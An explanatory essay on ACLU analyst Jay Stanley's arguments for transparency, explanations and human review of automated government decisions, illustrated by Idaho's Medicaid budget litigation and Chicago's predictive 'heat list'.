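# Jay Stanley on algorithmic decisions, due process and explainability

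## Why Stanley thinks automated judgments need human review

Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates, lobbies and campaigns to protect Americans' rights under the Constitution and federal law. He edits Free Future, the ACLU's blog on emerging technology, and has written about computers that judge people since 2012. Before joining the ACLU, he was an analyst at the research firm Forrester and an editor of political news. An older ACLU biography lists a master's degree in American history. His posts on algorithms draw on legal history and the sociology of bureaucracy at least as much as on computer science. He thinks that when an institution lets a computer judge a person, outsiders must be able to inspect how the computer works, the person must be able to learn the reasons, and a human must have the power to overturn the result.

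### Due process

American lawyers would recognise most of that as due process. Under the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. Since 1970 the Supreme Court has treated welfare payments as property that an eligible person cannot lose without such procedure. Fair procedure normally means notice, reasons and a hearing. Officials tell the person what they are about to do and why, early enough for the person to respond, and a neutral decision maker then considers the response, sometimes only on paper. Someone who does not know why a benefit stopped does not know what to dispute, so officials need to give reasons.

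The Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* set out a cost-benefit test for how much procedure a person gets. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed the importance of the benefit to him, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against him, reasoning that medical reports were reliable enough for a hearing afterwards to suffice. The risk of error is harder to weigh for software, since nobody outside an agency can estimate the error rate of a formula that the agency keeps secret.

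The terms used in the debate over algorithms correspond loosely to these older requirements. Transparency means disclosing how a system works, including its formula or code, its data, its error rates and the value choices built into it. Explainability means being able to tell the person affected why the system reached its result in that person's case. Contestability means being able, in practice, to challenge a decision before someone with the power to change it. An institution can provide any one of these without the others. In *Why Computers Will Get Less Logical, And What it Means For Privacy*, a March 2014 post, Stanley imagined a man phoning his insurer to ask why it had dropped him. The representative cannot tell him, because nobody at the company knows. Publishing the code would not help the man much, and neither would a perfectly clear reason from a clerk with no authority to act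 on his reply.

Some governments have written these protections into law. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) calls France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 arguably the international gold standard. The act requires French agencies to tell people when they have automated an administrative decision, open the algorithm to public records requests, and allow appeals to a human reviewer.

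### Rules, judgment and escape valves

Stanley made his own case most fully in two posts in April 2015. In *The Coming Power Struggles Over the "Internet of Things"*, posted on April 1, Stanley (2015) began with a DVD whose makers had blocked the fast-forward button, then compared computers with bureaucracies. Both take information in a standard form, process it by rules and produce a result: "Data in, decision out." In the sequel, *The Internet of Kafkaesque Things*, posted on April 7, he asked what happens to people whose lives do not fit that form.

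Stanley's argument starts with nineteenth-century American judges, many of whom saw their work as a nearly mechanical process of finding the rule, applying it and announcing the result. In the early twentieth century, a school of legal thinkers called the Legal Realists attacked this view. They argued that general rules cannot anticipate every situation, so anyone who applies a rule to a case of any complexity has to use judgment. Stanley compares a rule to a fractal, a shape with an obvious inside and outside but an edge that looks more tangled the closer one looks.

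Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron give an example in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020). Arkansas had sent nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed, then replaced the visits with an algorithm. The new system cut an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Giving more care to people with foot problems is sensible, but the rule did not cover people without a foot. A nurse in the room would have seen the problem at once.

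But if applying rules always takes judgment, it is hard to say what separates a judge from a dictator. Stanley credits the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises with seeing how serious this problem is for the rule of law. He thinks the best solution so far is what he calls guided discretion, in which the decision maker follows the settled core of the law, uses personal judgment at the margins, and is subject to review and appeal. By "judge" he means anyone who applies rules to individuals, including benefits clerks and police officers. Such people need the law to keep them from becoming petty tyrants, and they need discretion so that they don't have to do things they know are unjust, as when mandatory sentencing rules forced a federal judge to give a 24-year-old 55 years for three marijuana sales.

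Stanley argues that bureaucracies survive their own rigidity because they have ways to make exceptions. Some are formal, such as an appeals process or a senior official who can grant exceptions. Others are informal, such as customs or a clerk's willingness to break a rule to fix a silly result. "Every voicemail system needs the option to press zero," he writes. A program has no way to make exceptions unless someone adds one. Stanley also made the stronger claim that software could not make its own exceptions, because weighing extenuating circumstances takes general knowledge of the world. Computer scientists called such problems "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level intelligence.

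The two claims support different conclusions. An agency that uses software can also run an appeals office, so the lack of a way to get an exception is the institution's failure, and the institution can fix it. Only the stronger claim gives a reason to think exceptions must come from a person.

The last step of Stanley's argument is that policy can change when programmers write it into code. He relies on *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article by Citron, a law professor. Like any translation, writing policy into code requires interpretive choices, and the gap between human language and code is unusually wide. Programmers have biases and often know little about the policy. Offices also use informal practices to fill gaps in the written rules, and the code may omit them. In one of Citron's examples, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. Each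 was in effect a new policy that no official had adopted and the public had had no chance to oppose.

Citron proposes ways to adapt due process to automated decisions. Systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that agencies can give real reasons in their notices. Because people tend to defer to computers, hearing officers should explain in detail how far they relied on the machine's output. Agencies should publish their source code, test it and let the public comment, and they should leave decisions that call for discretion to people. She also argues that courts applying *Mathews* should count the benefit of an expert's review of the software to everyone in the program, because a single faulty rule can affect them all. Paying for that review looks extravagant if courts consider only one person's claim. Stanley later found a case that closely fits her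 account in Idaho's formula for Medicaid budgets, and he similarly demands open code.

### Consequences and institutions

Two earlier strands of Stanley's writing explain why he would not exempt simple software from human review. In *Computers vs. Humans*, Stanley (2012) considered whether a computer can invade someone's privacy if no human reads the messages it scans, and quoted several commentators who thought it could not. One was Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, who wrote of an airline passenger screening system that the computer "has no idea what those zeros and ones represent".

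Stanley replied the next day in *Privacy, Computers, and Consequences (Computers vs. Humans Part 2)* (2012), arguing that people fear the consequences of being overheard and that the listener's intelligence matters little. People confide in strangers in a stuck elevator and talk freely in front of those who do not speak their language, because nothing will come of it. Even a crude program has many consequences if it can alert an analyst or pass its alert to other programs that make later judgments. The worst combination, he wrote, is "dumbness that reverberates". The same point applies to due process, where *Mathews* also begins with what the person stands to lose. Someone whose benefit is controlled by a program needs protection whether that program is a spreadsheet or a neural network.

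A few days before those posts, Stanley (2012) also argued in *Legal Responsibility As Computers Get More Unpredictable* that whoever deploys a computer for real decisions stays responsible for them, even when its programmers cannot predict or explain what it does. He expected the gap between what programmers intend and what computers do to grow, and thought fairness and due process would likely suffer.

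His other supporting idea concerns organisations. Stanley (2013), in *How Can Smart, Ethical Individuals Form Dumb, Amoral Government Agencies?*, borrowed the concept of emergence from complexity theory. Simulated birds following a few simple rules produce intricate flocking, and he suggested that intelligent officials can produce the reverse, an "emergent dumbness". He offered five possible causes:

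- Officials think it their duty to set personal judgment aside.
- Groups drift into consensus.
- Everyone assumes that somebody else will deal with the problem.
- People loyal to the organisation rise above people loyal to its purpose.
- Those who make the decisions never meet those who suffer from them.

He admitted that he had not read the scholarship on the question, so his list is best read as a set of reasonable guesses. The pressures he lists also pose a problem for his own remedy, because a human reviewer inside an agency works under all of them, and a reviewer who approves whatever the screen shows does not work as an escape valve.

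### The case against

Stanley concedes the most obvious objection, which is that discretion lets in racism, whim and personal dislike. Appeals smooth out the quirks of individuals but do little about a prejudice that the reviewers share. In 2012 he had granted that airport body scanners have the advantage of not discriminating against Muslims. Bell (2021) raises the same weakness of discretion in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, writing that artificial intelligence could in theory reduce inconsistent decisions by low-level officials, although its opacity is also a problem. Stanley answers that escape valves do more good than harm overall. That may be true, but the claim needs evidence and he gives none.

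Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest opposing case in *A Right to a Human Decision* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2020). He examined the idea behind Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which lets people refuse certain decisions that a machine makes alone, and found that none of four possible justifications supports a general right to a human decision. On accuracy, he argued that machine learning often makes fewer mistakes than people do at the same task. He cited a study of domestic violence arraignments which estimated that machine forecasts could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. On dignity, he pointed out that a hurried official judging a stranger in public can be more humiliating than a computer. He also noted that criminal courts are already opaque to most of the people who pass through them.

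Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. People could enforce it in court, and its standard would cover due process, privacy and equality. He would also keep machines out of decisions that depend on moral judgment or have no good measurable outcome to predict.

Huq and Stanley are closer than this suggests. Stanley accepts that a machine can make some initial decisions, but he wants a person to be able to correct them. Huq accepts that a right to human involvement is most plausible if it applies after the machine has decided. They disagree about individuals whose circumstances the tool left out. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious person looked into it. Better calibration would put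 fewer people in Taylor's position but wouldn't help those who remained. However, reviewers who overrule a good tool on a hunch will add errors. Whether they fix more errors than they add is a factual question, and the same question applies to any extra safeguard under *Mathews*. The answer probably differs from program to program.

Huq recounts that in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consult a computer-generated risk score at sentencing but not treat it as the deciding factor. The court thought the process was fair because the data were public or came from the defendant, who could therefore deny or explain them. That falls short of Stanley's standard, because a defendant can confirm every fact that went into the score and still not know how the software weighed them.

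### From rigid software to language models

Much of the 2015 argument described computers as inflexible, which they were at the time. Stanley (2012), in *Will We Mold Ourselves To Match Our Data?*, had cited the writer David Auerbach's remark that computers could not understand a simple English conversation. The language models of 2026 can, and one given a letter from the Arkansas amputee will identify a missing foot as a foot problem and can recommend an exception. The claim that software cannot cope with circumstances its designers did not foresee is therefore no longer true in general, and human review needs a different defence.

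Most of the rest of Stanley's argument holds up. Rules can't cover every case, whoever or whatever applies them. Guided discretion arguably matters more than before, because a model that weighs extenuating circumstances is exercising discretion. Without law to guide it and review to correct it, the model is in the same position as the unsupervised judge in Stanley's argument. He partly expected this, predicting in a March 2014 post that as computers became more human-like, the quirks and biases of human brains would return in less predictable forms. *The Virtues of Dumbness* (Stanley, 2015) added that smarter machines force more value choices. A traffic light on a timer treats all drivers alike, but if it could identify the cars, it or its programmers would have to decide whether a surgeon should wait for a fast-food worker.

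Citron's point about translation still applies, but in a different form. An agency can now give a model the regulation in plain English, without needing a programmer to translate it into code. The model still has to interpret the regulation, and it does so case by case, perhaps not the same way twice. That makes its errors harder to count than Colorado's 900 wrong rules.

Human officials provide escape valves as well as flexibility. Cullen O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter write that when AI carries out a president's directives, the government may lose chances for officials to dissent or blow the whistle, a way to attribute errors, and enough delay for courts to step in. An article in Lawfare applies their work to the immigration system. According to Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), US agencies have sought since January 2025 to use language models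 to undo swaths of regulations with barely any human oversight.

Stanley has returned to the subject since language models appeared, most recently in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026). In March 2025, writing about cameras that use the same technology, he warned of systems just reliable enough that people stop checking them (*Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley, 2025). He was most direct that August, in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025), where he held that many of the old problems, including due process, are much the same for a neural network as for a formula in a spreadsheet. He added that language models make some of these problems worse, because they are more opaque and less predictable, and because their apparent intelligence tempts people to give them more decisions. He is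 right that the person affected needs the same protections either way. The likely failure has changed, however, because a language model, unlike the old software, may bend a rule for one applicant and not for the next, and give neither a reason they could challenge on appeal.

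## The Idaho Medicaid budget formula and K.W. v. Armstrong

Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, which the states run with federal money. It entitles some adults with developmental disabilities to care in an institution, but states may offer them support at home instead, which can cost less. Idaho's home-support program had about 3,600 participants when a group of them sued the state over how it decided what each could spend. Their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in 2012 and is still open in late 2026. Stanley wrote about it in 2017.

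### From assessment to dollar limit

Every year Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare gives each participant a budget, which is a ceiling on services. Medicaid pays the providers directly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), explained how the department calculated the ceiling. An assessor employed by a contractor visited the participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, and ticked boxes on a six-page form covering topics such as feeding, dressing, mobility, nursing and living situation. The assessor then typed the answers into a second form, where the budget tool assigned a dollar amount to each answer. Toileting had four possible answers, from "independent" to "total support", and total support added more to the budget than assistance.

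The tool started everyone from a fixed sum, called the constant, and adjusted it answer by answer. For 2011 to 2012, a plaintiff known as K.C. started at $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94. It then made further additions and subtractions to reach her final budget.

Anyone with the list of amounts could do this sum by hand, but it is harder to explain why K.C.'s age should reduce the budget by $3,190.68. Ritchie Eppink (2023), the plaintiffs' lawyer, told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* what he had pieced together: a department employee had used statistical software to predict people's future spending from their assessments and past spending. Linear regression, the standard method for such predictions, produces a constant with amounts added and subtracted. A model like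 this estimates what Medicaid is likely to pay for someone, which may differ from what the person needs. If people with some condition had received less help than they needed in the years the data covered, the formula would have treated their low spending as low need.

### Trade secrets and hidden cells

In July 2011 the department sent out notices with new budgets, some far lower than before. The state gave no reason for cutting the budget of one of Eppink's clients, a 40-year-old man called Matthew S. in the lawsuit, from $52,000 to $34,000, although its own assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence with fewer services. Christie Mathwig, who lived in rural Idaho and could not leave her house in an emergency without help, also got no reason for a 21% cut that would have ended her round-the-clock assistance.

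Eppink wrote to ask how the department calculated budgets from assessments, and its lawyers answered that the system was a trade secret, even though the department's own staff, not a company, had written the formulas. Thirteen people sued (on 18 January 2012, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page), and within weeks a federal judge ordered the state to disclose the system, a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet that computed each budget in hidden cells.

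The court also restored budgets to their earlier levels and barred cuts until the department could explain them properly. By 2016 the court had rejected all three versions of the notice that the department had proposed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, backed the plaintiffs in 2015, holding that a notice was inadequate if it did not give the reason for a budget reduction.

By this stage the formula was no longer secret. The notice came with copies of the assessor's forms, so participants could see this year's answers, but they still might not learn why the answers had changed. Under the third version, an assessor could tick a box saying that a participant's ability to dress had improved and that the assessor had "verified" it, without adding that the information came from somebody else, so the participant would not know whose account to dispute.

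### The ruling of March 2016

By 2016 the case covered all of the program's participants and applicants. Judge B. Lynn Winmill first examined the data behind the tool. The department started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. Others had gaps or impossible values, including a $24 million budget for one person. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733. The court put the loss at 66% of the original sample, but that figure fits only the roughly 2,200 records left after the first discard. The department lost nearly four-fifths of the original 3,512.

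The state replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. A sample of 733 may well be big enough for a formula of this kind if the missing records resemble the surviving ones, but here they differed, at least by region. The department's own analyst, Derrick Snow, found that the area around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. The court added that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones.

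The department had never counted how often the tool set a budget too low, so there were only staff estimates. Jean Christensen, a program manager, estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the tool gave them, and Snow estimated up to 10%. That would be between 360 and 540 people. The department also had not checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily, and it had not recalibrated the tool every year, although it knew it should. Christensen testified that the department had always meant to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

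The state also pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that hundreds of people could have too little even if the average participant had enough. He did not mention another weakness in the state's argument. A budget is a limit on spending, so average spending will be below the average budget even if many of the limits are much too low.

Staff had once reconsidered budgets by hand, a step that no longer existed by 2016, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. That figure is not the tool's error rate, because people who thought their budgets were too low were presumably more likely to ask for a review, and an increase does not prove that the original budget was wrong. Still, nobody had shown that the tool worked well, and staff who knew the program disagreed with it in most of the cases they reviewed.

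Few participants could use the appeal that remained. One of two program managers reviewed the file first, and could raise the budget only if "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so Christensen relied on her own judgment, and people she turned down got no reasons. When an appeal over a service plan reached a hearing, the hearing officer could send the plan back but could not change the budget. At least 859 participants had no guardian and no close relative living with them. Christensen said she was "not aware that we do anything" to make sure that appeals got filed for people who had nobody to help.

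Participants also could not use the best evidence against an assessment, the booklet in which the assessor had recorded their scores. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let people look at the booklet but not copy it or bring it to a hearing, because the publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared lost sales and coaching. Winmill applied the *Mathews* balancing test and found that the risk of wrongful cuts outweighed the publisher's concerns. He thought a protective order and disclosure of only the relevant pages would address most of those concerns.

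He held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their property arbitrarily, in violation of due process. The two sides' statistical experts disagreed about how to repair it, and he left that question open. He gave the department 90 days to file four plans:

- to let participants see the parts of the booklet they needed and use them in an appeal;
- to find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut;
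- to define "health and safety" and the evidence it required;
- to improve the tool and test it regularly.

Winmill dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that the budgets were discriminatory on their face, and he refused to rule that Idaho had to ignore budget limits. The plaintiffs had a right to a reliable method and a workable appeal, but not to any particular amount of money.

In June 2016, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho issued a *Partial Declaratory Judgment* giving participants the right to inspect and copy the department's budget methods, software and underlying data. In a settlement later that year, the state agreed to build a new tool with an outside consultant. Courthouse News quoted Winmill as expecting that this might take two years, with existing budgets staying in place meanwhile.

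### What Stanley made of the case

*Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) is mostly an interview with Eppink. Stanley thought the case had received little if any national coverage. He wrote that Idaho's Medicaid bureaucracy was making "arbitrary and irrational decisions" while fighting efforts to make it explain them, and he called the lack of transparency unconscionable. He argued that algorithms are often highly complicated, and become more so when combined with bureaucracies, so the public must be able to see how they work. He also saw the case as an example of how intelligent officials can be stupid collectively, and of the problems Citron had described in turning policy into code.

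The Idaho case supports Stanley's conclusion better than it supports his reason for it. The tool was not complicated, and few people would now call it artificial intelligence. It was a black box because the department refused to show it and nobody there could explain all of it. A court order ended the secrecy within weeks, but working out why the formula treated people as it did took months of gathering evidence and three hired experts. Publishing the spreadsheet in 2011 would have let participants check the arithmetic, but it would not have helped most of them understand why their budgets had dropped.

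The explanation of how this happened comes mainly from Eppink. He told Stanley that when he questioned officials under oath about how an assessment became a dollar figure, each pointed to a colleague, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle." He was more exact in his Senate testimony, saying that the officials knew budgets had fallen after the department re-ran its model, but none could say why the new version cut some people's budgets so severely. Winmill's opinion does not mention officials pointing to one another, and it draws on detailed testimony from Snow about the data. So the department had someone who knew how the tool had been put together but, if Eppink is right, no one who could explain its effect on a particular person.

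Eppink also blamed a general human tendency to trust whatever a computer produces. He offered this as an impression, and the record supports it only in part. Managers let an untested formula run for years, but the staff who once reconsidered budgets overruled the software most of the time.

Third, he said that testing the tool had cost his side "probably $50,000", and he doubted that a state agency would spend that much unless it expected to be sued. (In 2023 he put the cost of the experts at over $40,000.) That $50,000 is about $14 for each participant, and less than three times Matthew S.'s cut. The court ordered Idaho to pay eight times as much, $400,234, in interim legal fees. If judges counted the benefit of testing to everyone in a program, as Citron proposes, this would be an easy case. It is less clear that lawsuits are a good way to get agencies to test, since Idaho's lawyers had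 advised the department to stop testing because of this one.

Eppink had a hunch that similar things were happening across the country, and he was probably right that such systems are common. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, compares the algorithms that five states use to decide who is eligible for Medicaid home care. Calo and Citron describe the trouble Arkansas had with its own algorithm.

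### The replacement and its manual

For its new system, the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale (SIS-A), an assessment published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). The assessor and the participant go through 49 items and try to agree on ratings from 0 to 4 for the kind of support needed, how often, and for how long. The department also replaced its statistical regression with a method that is much easier to explain. It would take a typical package of services for people with similar needs and living arrangements and multiply the hours by the rates it pays.

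In 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for participants to have access to the manual that tells assessors how to score. AAIDD refused, although it sold the manual on its website for $130. The state argued that participants did not need the manual. Its proposed notice would give them every rating, the scoring key, the services assumed and the price of each, far more than anyone had received in 2011.

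In August 2023, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled against the state in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. She wrote that without the manual, the assessment "remains a black box". For example, a participant could see a rating for "interacting with community members", but only the manual listed what the assessor was supposed to consider in giving it. A participant who did not know these instructions could not show that the assessor had broken them. The plaintiffs asked for access only on request, after a budget cut, and Dale suggested that independent assessors with the manual could instead help people appeal. But AAIDD would not let participants have it "under any circumstances", and had already given notice that it would not renew its contract. The ruling does not bind the 20 other states and the District of Columbia that, according to the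 Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023), used the same assessment.

The court refused to reverse Dale's decision in March 2024, and Idaho had to look for another tool. The plaintiffs' lawyers accused the department of gambling on a secret method. Winmill disagreed in the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had evaluated the SIS-A before the department chose it, and apparently nobody had asked whether the manual could be made public.

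Winmill did hold the department in civil contempt on other grounds, because it had postponed the new system on its own and missed a June 2022 deadline. Conditions on federal pandemic funding would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side, but it neither sought money to do that nor asked the court for more time. Winmill called the question close, noted the department's serious efforts, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. After thirteen years on the case, he added that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements that reform whole departments.

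After a 2024 workshop on automated government decisions, Susan Landau, James Dempsey and colleagues recommended that agencies design systems from the start so that people can challenge the results, and argued that challenges also help an agency find systematic errors. Idaho's four plans of 2016 instead added a way to challenge budgets to an existing system, and the settlement then required a new tool without making anyone check the publisher's terms first. Asking AAIDD before choosing the tool might have saved years. The department also had no routine for learning from the old reconsiderations. If staff were raising 62% of the budgets they saw, it had good reason to examine the formula.

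The ability to challenge a budget also doesn't guarantee that the budget is adequate. Eppink told the Senate that early data showed the SIS-A system could produce budgets that met the needs of 23% of one group only "somewhat" and those of another 23% "not at all". He wanted federal agencies to require independent audits before and after such systems go into use, and to involve the people affected throughout. His reason was that a single lawsuit over one program in a small state had already taken 11 years.

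The case has now lasted almost 15 years. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a paper submitted to legislators in January 2026, described the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare as "back to square one". It attributes the delay to new concerns from the plaintiffs' lawyers and to the court, but omits the department's own decision to postpone. The department published a final recommendation on a new assessment in February, a report from the court-appointed special master on 13 October, and information about a "LON Pilot" on 21 October. Connecticut's Level of Need tool has the same initials, and its *Connecticut Level of Need Assessment and Screening Tool Manual* (2022) is public. If Idaho is testing that tool, the dispute over the SIS-A manual should not recur.

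Until a new system is ready, each participant keeps the highest budget they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. That freeze has probably protected people more than any explanation the state has given them, but it does not cover the rates the state pays providers. The January paper set out an option to remove money added for the settlement. Together with an earlier cut, this would lower the rate for residential support by 10%, and participants could not reverse it by appealing their individual budgets.

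## Police systems that flag people: Chicago's heat list and Flock's pattern alerts

Idaho had to send a letter when it cut someone's care budget, but police don't have to tell anyone when they decide a person is worth watching. The main constitutional limit on what they do next is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts mostly apply it afterwards, when a defendant asks a judge to throw out evidence, so people whom police stop by mistake and let go rarely get a hearing. Stanley has written about two systems that flag people for police: a Chicago list of people at risk of gun violence, and license plate cameras from the company Flock Safety.

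### How Chicago ranked people

Chicago's police department began using computer models in 2012 to predict who would shoot someone or get shot. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for them. The department called its list the Strategic Subject List, but it became better known as the heat list. Each person on it had a risk score, which ranked them by their predicted chance of being involved in a shooting.

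Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the 2013 pilot for RAND, a research organisation. The version they studied drew on the sociologist Andrew Papachristos's finding that homicide victims tend to be connected to one another. It counted how many people arrested alongside someone had later died by homicide, and how many people arrested with those associates had. Recent links counted for more, and the estimated risk rose faster with each additional link. Some people's estimated risk was thousands of times the general public's, probably in part because of the curve the designers had chosen, so the designers capped the score at 500.

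Each of the 22 police districts was to get the 20 highest-scoring people in its area, plus everyone at the cap. Headquarters staff then changed some of the names based on their own intelligence. The final list had 426 people. District commanders received no specific instructions about what to do with the list, and most told officers to contact the people on it, either by visiting them or when they happened to see them.

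### Guilt by association

Stanley responded to press reports about the list in *Chicago Police "Heat List" Renews Old Fears About Government Flagging and Tagging*, which the ACLU posted on 25 February 2014. One report concerned a man who was surprised when police came to his home and told him he was on the list. Stanley wrote that the man had no criminal arrests, but the man had several for minor offences and one misdemeanour conviction.

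Stanley's main objection was that the list treated people as guilty by association, which he considered wrong even if its statistics were valid. A person on the list might really have a higher risk of crime but stay innocent, and police would still have treated them as dangerous because of what other people did. He compared this to a man whose credit rating fell because other customers of a shop he used were bad at repaying their debts.

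The statistics did have some predictive value. Within a year, three of the 426 people on the list had died by homicide, a rate of 0.7%. That was about twice the rate among other arrestees with a link to a homicide victim, and more than 200 times the rate among Chicagoans with no criminal record. But the list did not include 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year. The designers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a high success rate for such a rare event, but it combines people who fired guns with people who were shot, and the other 71% were neither.

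Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has a general answer to the fairness objection. His book *Just Algorithms* (2021) defends risk assessment in criminal justice, provided that the tools address the right legal question, have been properly validated and treat people fairly. A judge who decides that a defendant looks dangerous also generalises from other people, but less openly and usually less accurately. If generalising is unfair, so is nearly every decision about bail or parole.

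That is a good answer where an official has to make a prediction anyway, as a judge setting bail does. The people on the heat list were not awaiting a decision, so nobody had to make a prediction about them, and the alternative to the score was often no decision at all. The first version also relied entirely on what had happened to a person's associates, which is a very clear case of what Stanley objects to. The police already knew most of the people on the list, though, and the average person on it had 19 earlier arrests.

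### Closer scrutiny

Stanley also warned that the list's predictions could be self-fulfilling. He argued that, with so many laws, police who watch anyone closely enough will probably find an offence.

The RAND evaluation is the best test of this. The department would not assign people to the list at random, but district quotas and changes at headquarters had left off some people who scored as high as those on it. Saunders and colleagues started with 17,754 arrestees who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, race, police record and risk score, which produced a comparison group statistically equivalent to 273 people. They then compared this group with the listed people over the following year.

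Being on the list had no detectable effect on a person's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell, but the decline had begun months before the list came out. People on the list were 50% more likely than the comparison group to have an officer fill in a contact card about them, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

The last figure is uncertain because it rests on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, and the study's margin of error runs from about 1.2 to 6.7 times. This was also the only one of five outcomes to show a clear difference, so chance may have played a part.

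If the effect is real, it doesn't seem to have happened the way Stanley expected. Arrests in general did not rise significantly, and the extra police contact did not account for the extra shooting arrests. The department's explanation to the evaluators was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That might mean police caught more of the people responsible, as Saunders and colleagues thought possible, or that they arrested whoever was on the list. The evaluators could not tell which. Either way, later versions of the model counted arrests for violence, so an arrest that resulted from being on the list could raise the person's next score.

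### From 400 names to 400,000

Chicago's list originally had 400 names, and Stanley asked, "Why not 4,000 or 40,000?" He imagined police giving every citizen a risk rating and using Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, to see it displayed above each person's head. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, nearly ten times 40,000. Police had arrested each of them at least once in a four-year period, some only for nonviolent offences.

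Most of those people probably got no special attention. A police spokesman said that only scores of 250 and above drew the department's attention, but Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that 287,404 people had scores above 250. A force of about 12,000 officers could not have monitored them all. Between 2013 and 2016, police reportedly made just over 1,400 visits to warn people about their risk. So Stanley was right that the scoring would spread, but police's active use of the scores stayed closer to the scale he had first heard about.

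### Publishing the algorithm

Stanley wanted every aspect of the program to be public except the names and personal data of the people in it. In 2017, after a long legal fight, the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained some of this information, in a version of the data without names. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the public copy, gives the eight factors behind the score. They include age at latest arrest, gang affiliation and the number of times a person had been shot, but not race or sex. The number of murdered associates was no longer a factor by then. The police department would not disclose how much weight each factor had, the Associated Press reported in *Chicago police department defends use of watch list*.

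Outsiders soon worked out much of how the scores were calculated. Posadas found that age accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores, with younger people scoring higher. Police would have known without an algorithm that young people are more often involved in shootings. But the 89% figure covers all 400,000 people. Near the top of the list, where almost everyone would have been young, factors such as having been shot before probably affected the order more than age did.

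Bryan reports in *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* that Papachristos, whose research had inspired the list, also wanted the police to disclose how people got onto it and what happened to them afterwards. The department could not have met Stanley's demand in full, because as late as August 2019 it had not received the algorithm from the university. The university calculated the scores and sent them back, so an officer would have had no way to explain a particular one.

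### The department's case

Chicago's police argued that the list identified the right people. According to the AI Incident Database, they claimed that it included three out of four people shot in 2016 and 80% of those arrested over shootings, but nobody had independently verified this. In May of that year, Superintendent Eddie Johnson said that about 78% of the people killed and 84% of those wounded over a single weekend were on the list, as reported in *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"* (Miller, 2016).

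The significance of these numbers depends on which list the police meant. Johnson often said that 1,300 or 1,400 people drove the violence. If three-quarters of all victims had come from a group that small, the model would have been very good, but a *New York Times* analysis that Posadas cites found that the top 1,400 were involved in less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016. If the police meant everyone with a score, the claim is probably true but not very informative. Saunders and colleagues found that 79% of Chicago's homicide victims in 2013 and 2014 already had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with a recent arrest would include most victims without predicting anything.

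Even a figure somewhat below 20% would be high for 1,400 people in a city of 2.7 million. Part of that figure may be circular, though, because the scores already reflected shootings up to July 2016.

When the RAND study came out, the department replied that it concerned an obsolete model, which was a reasonable complaint. In a statement carried by Fox News, the department also said that version 5 was "more than 3 times as accurate" and that repeated evaluations had confirmed the model's accuracy. But the inspector general later found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. As with Idaho's budget formula, officials relied for years on a tool whose errors they had not measured.

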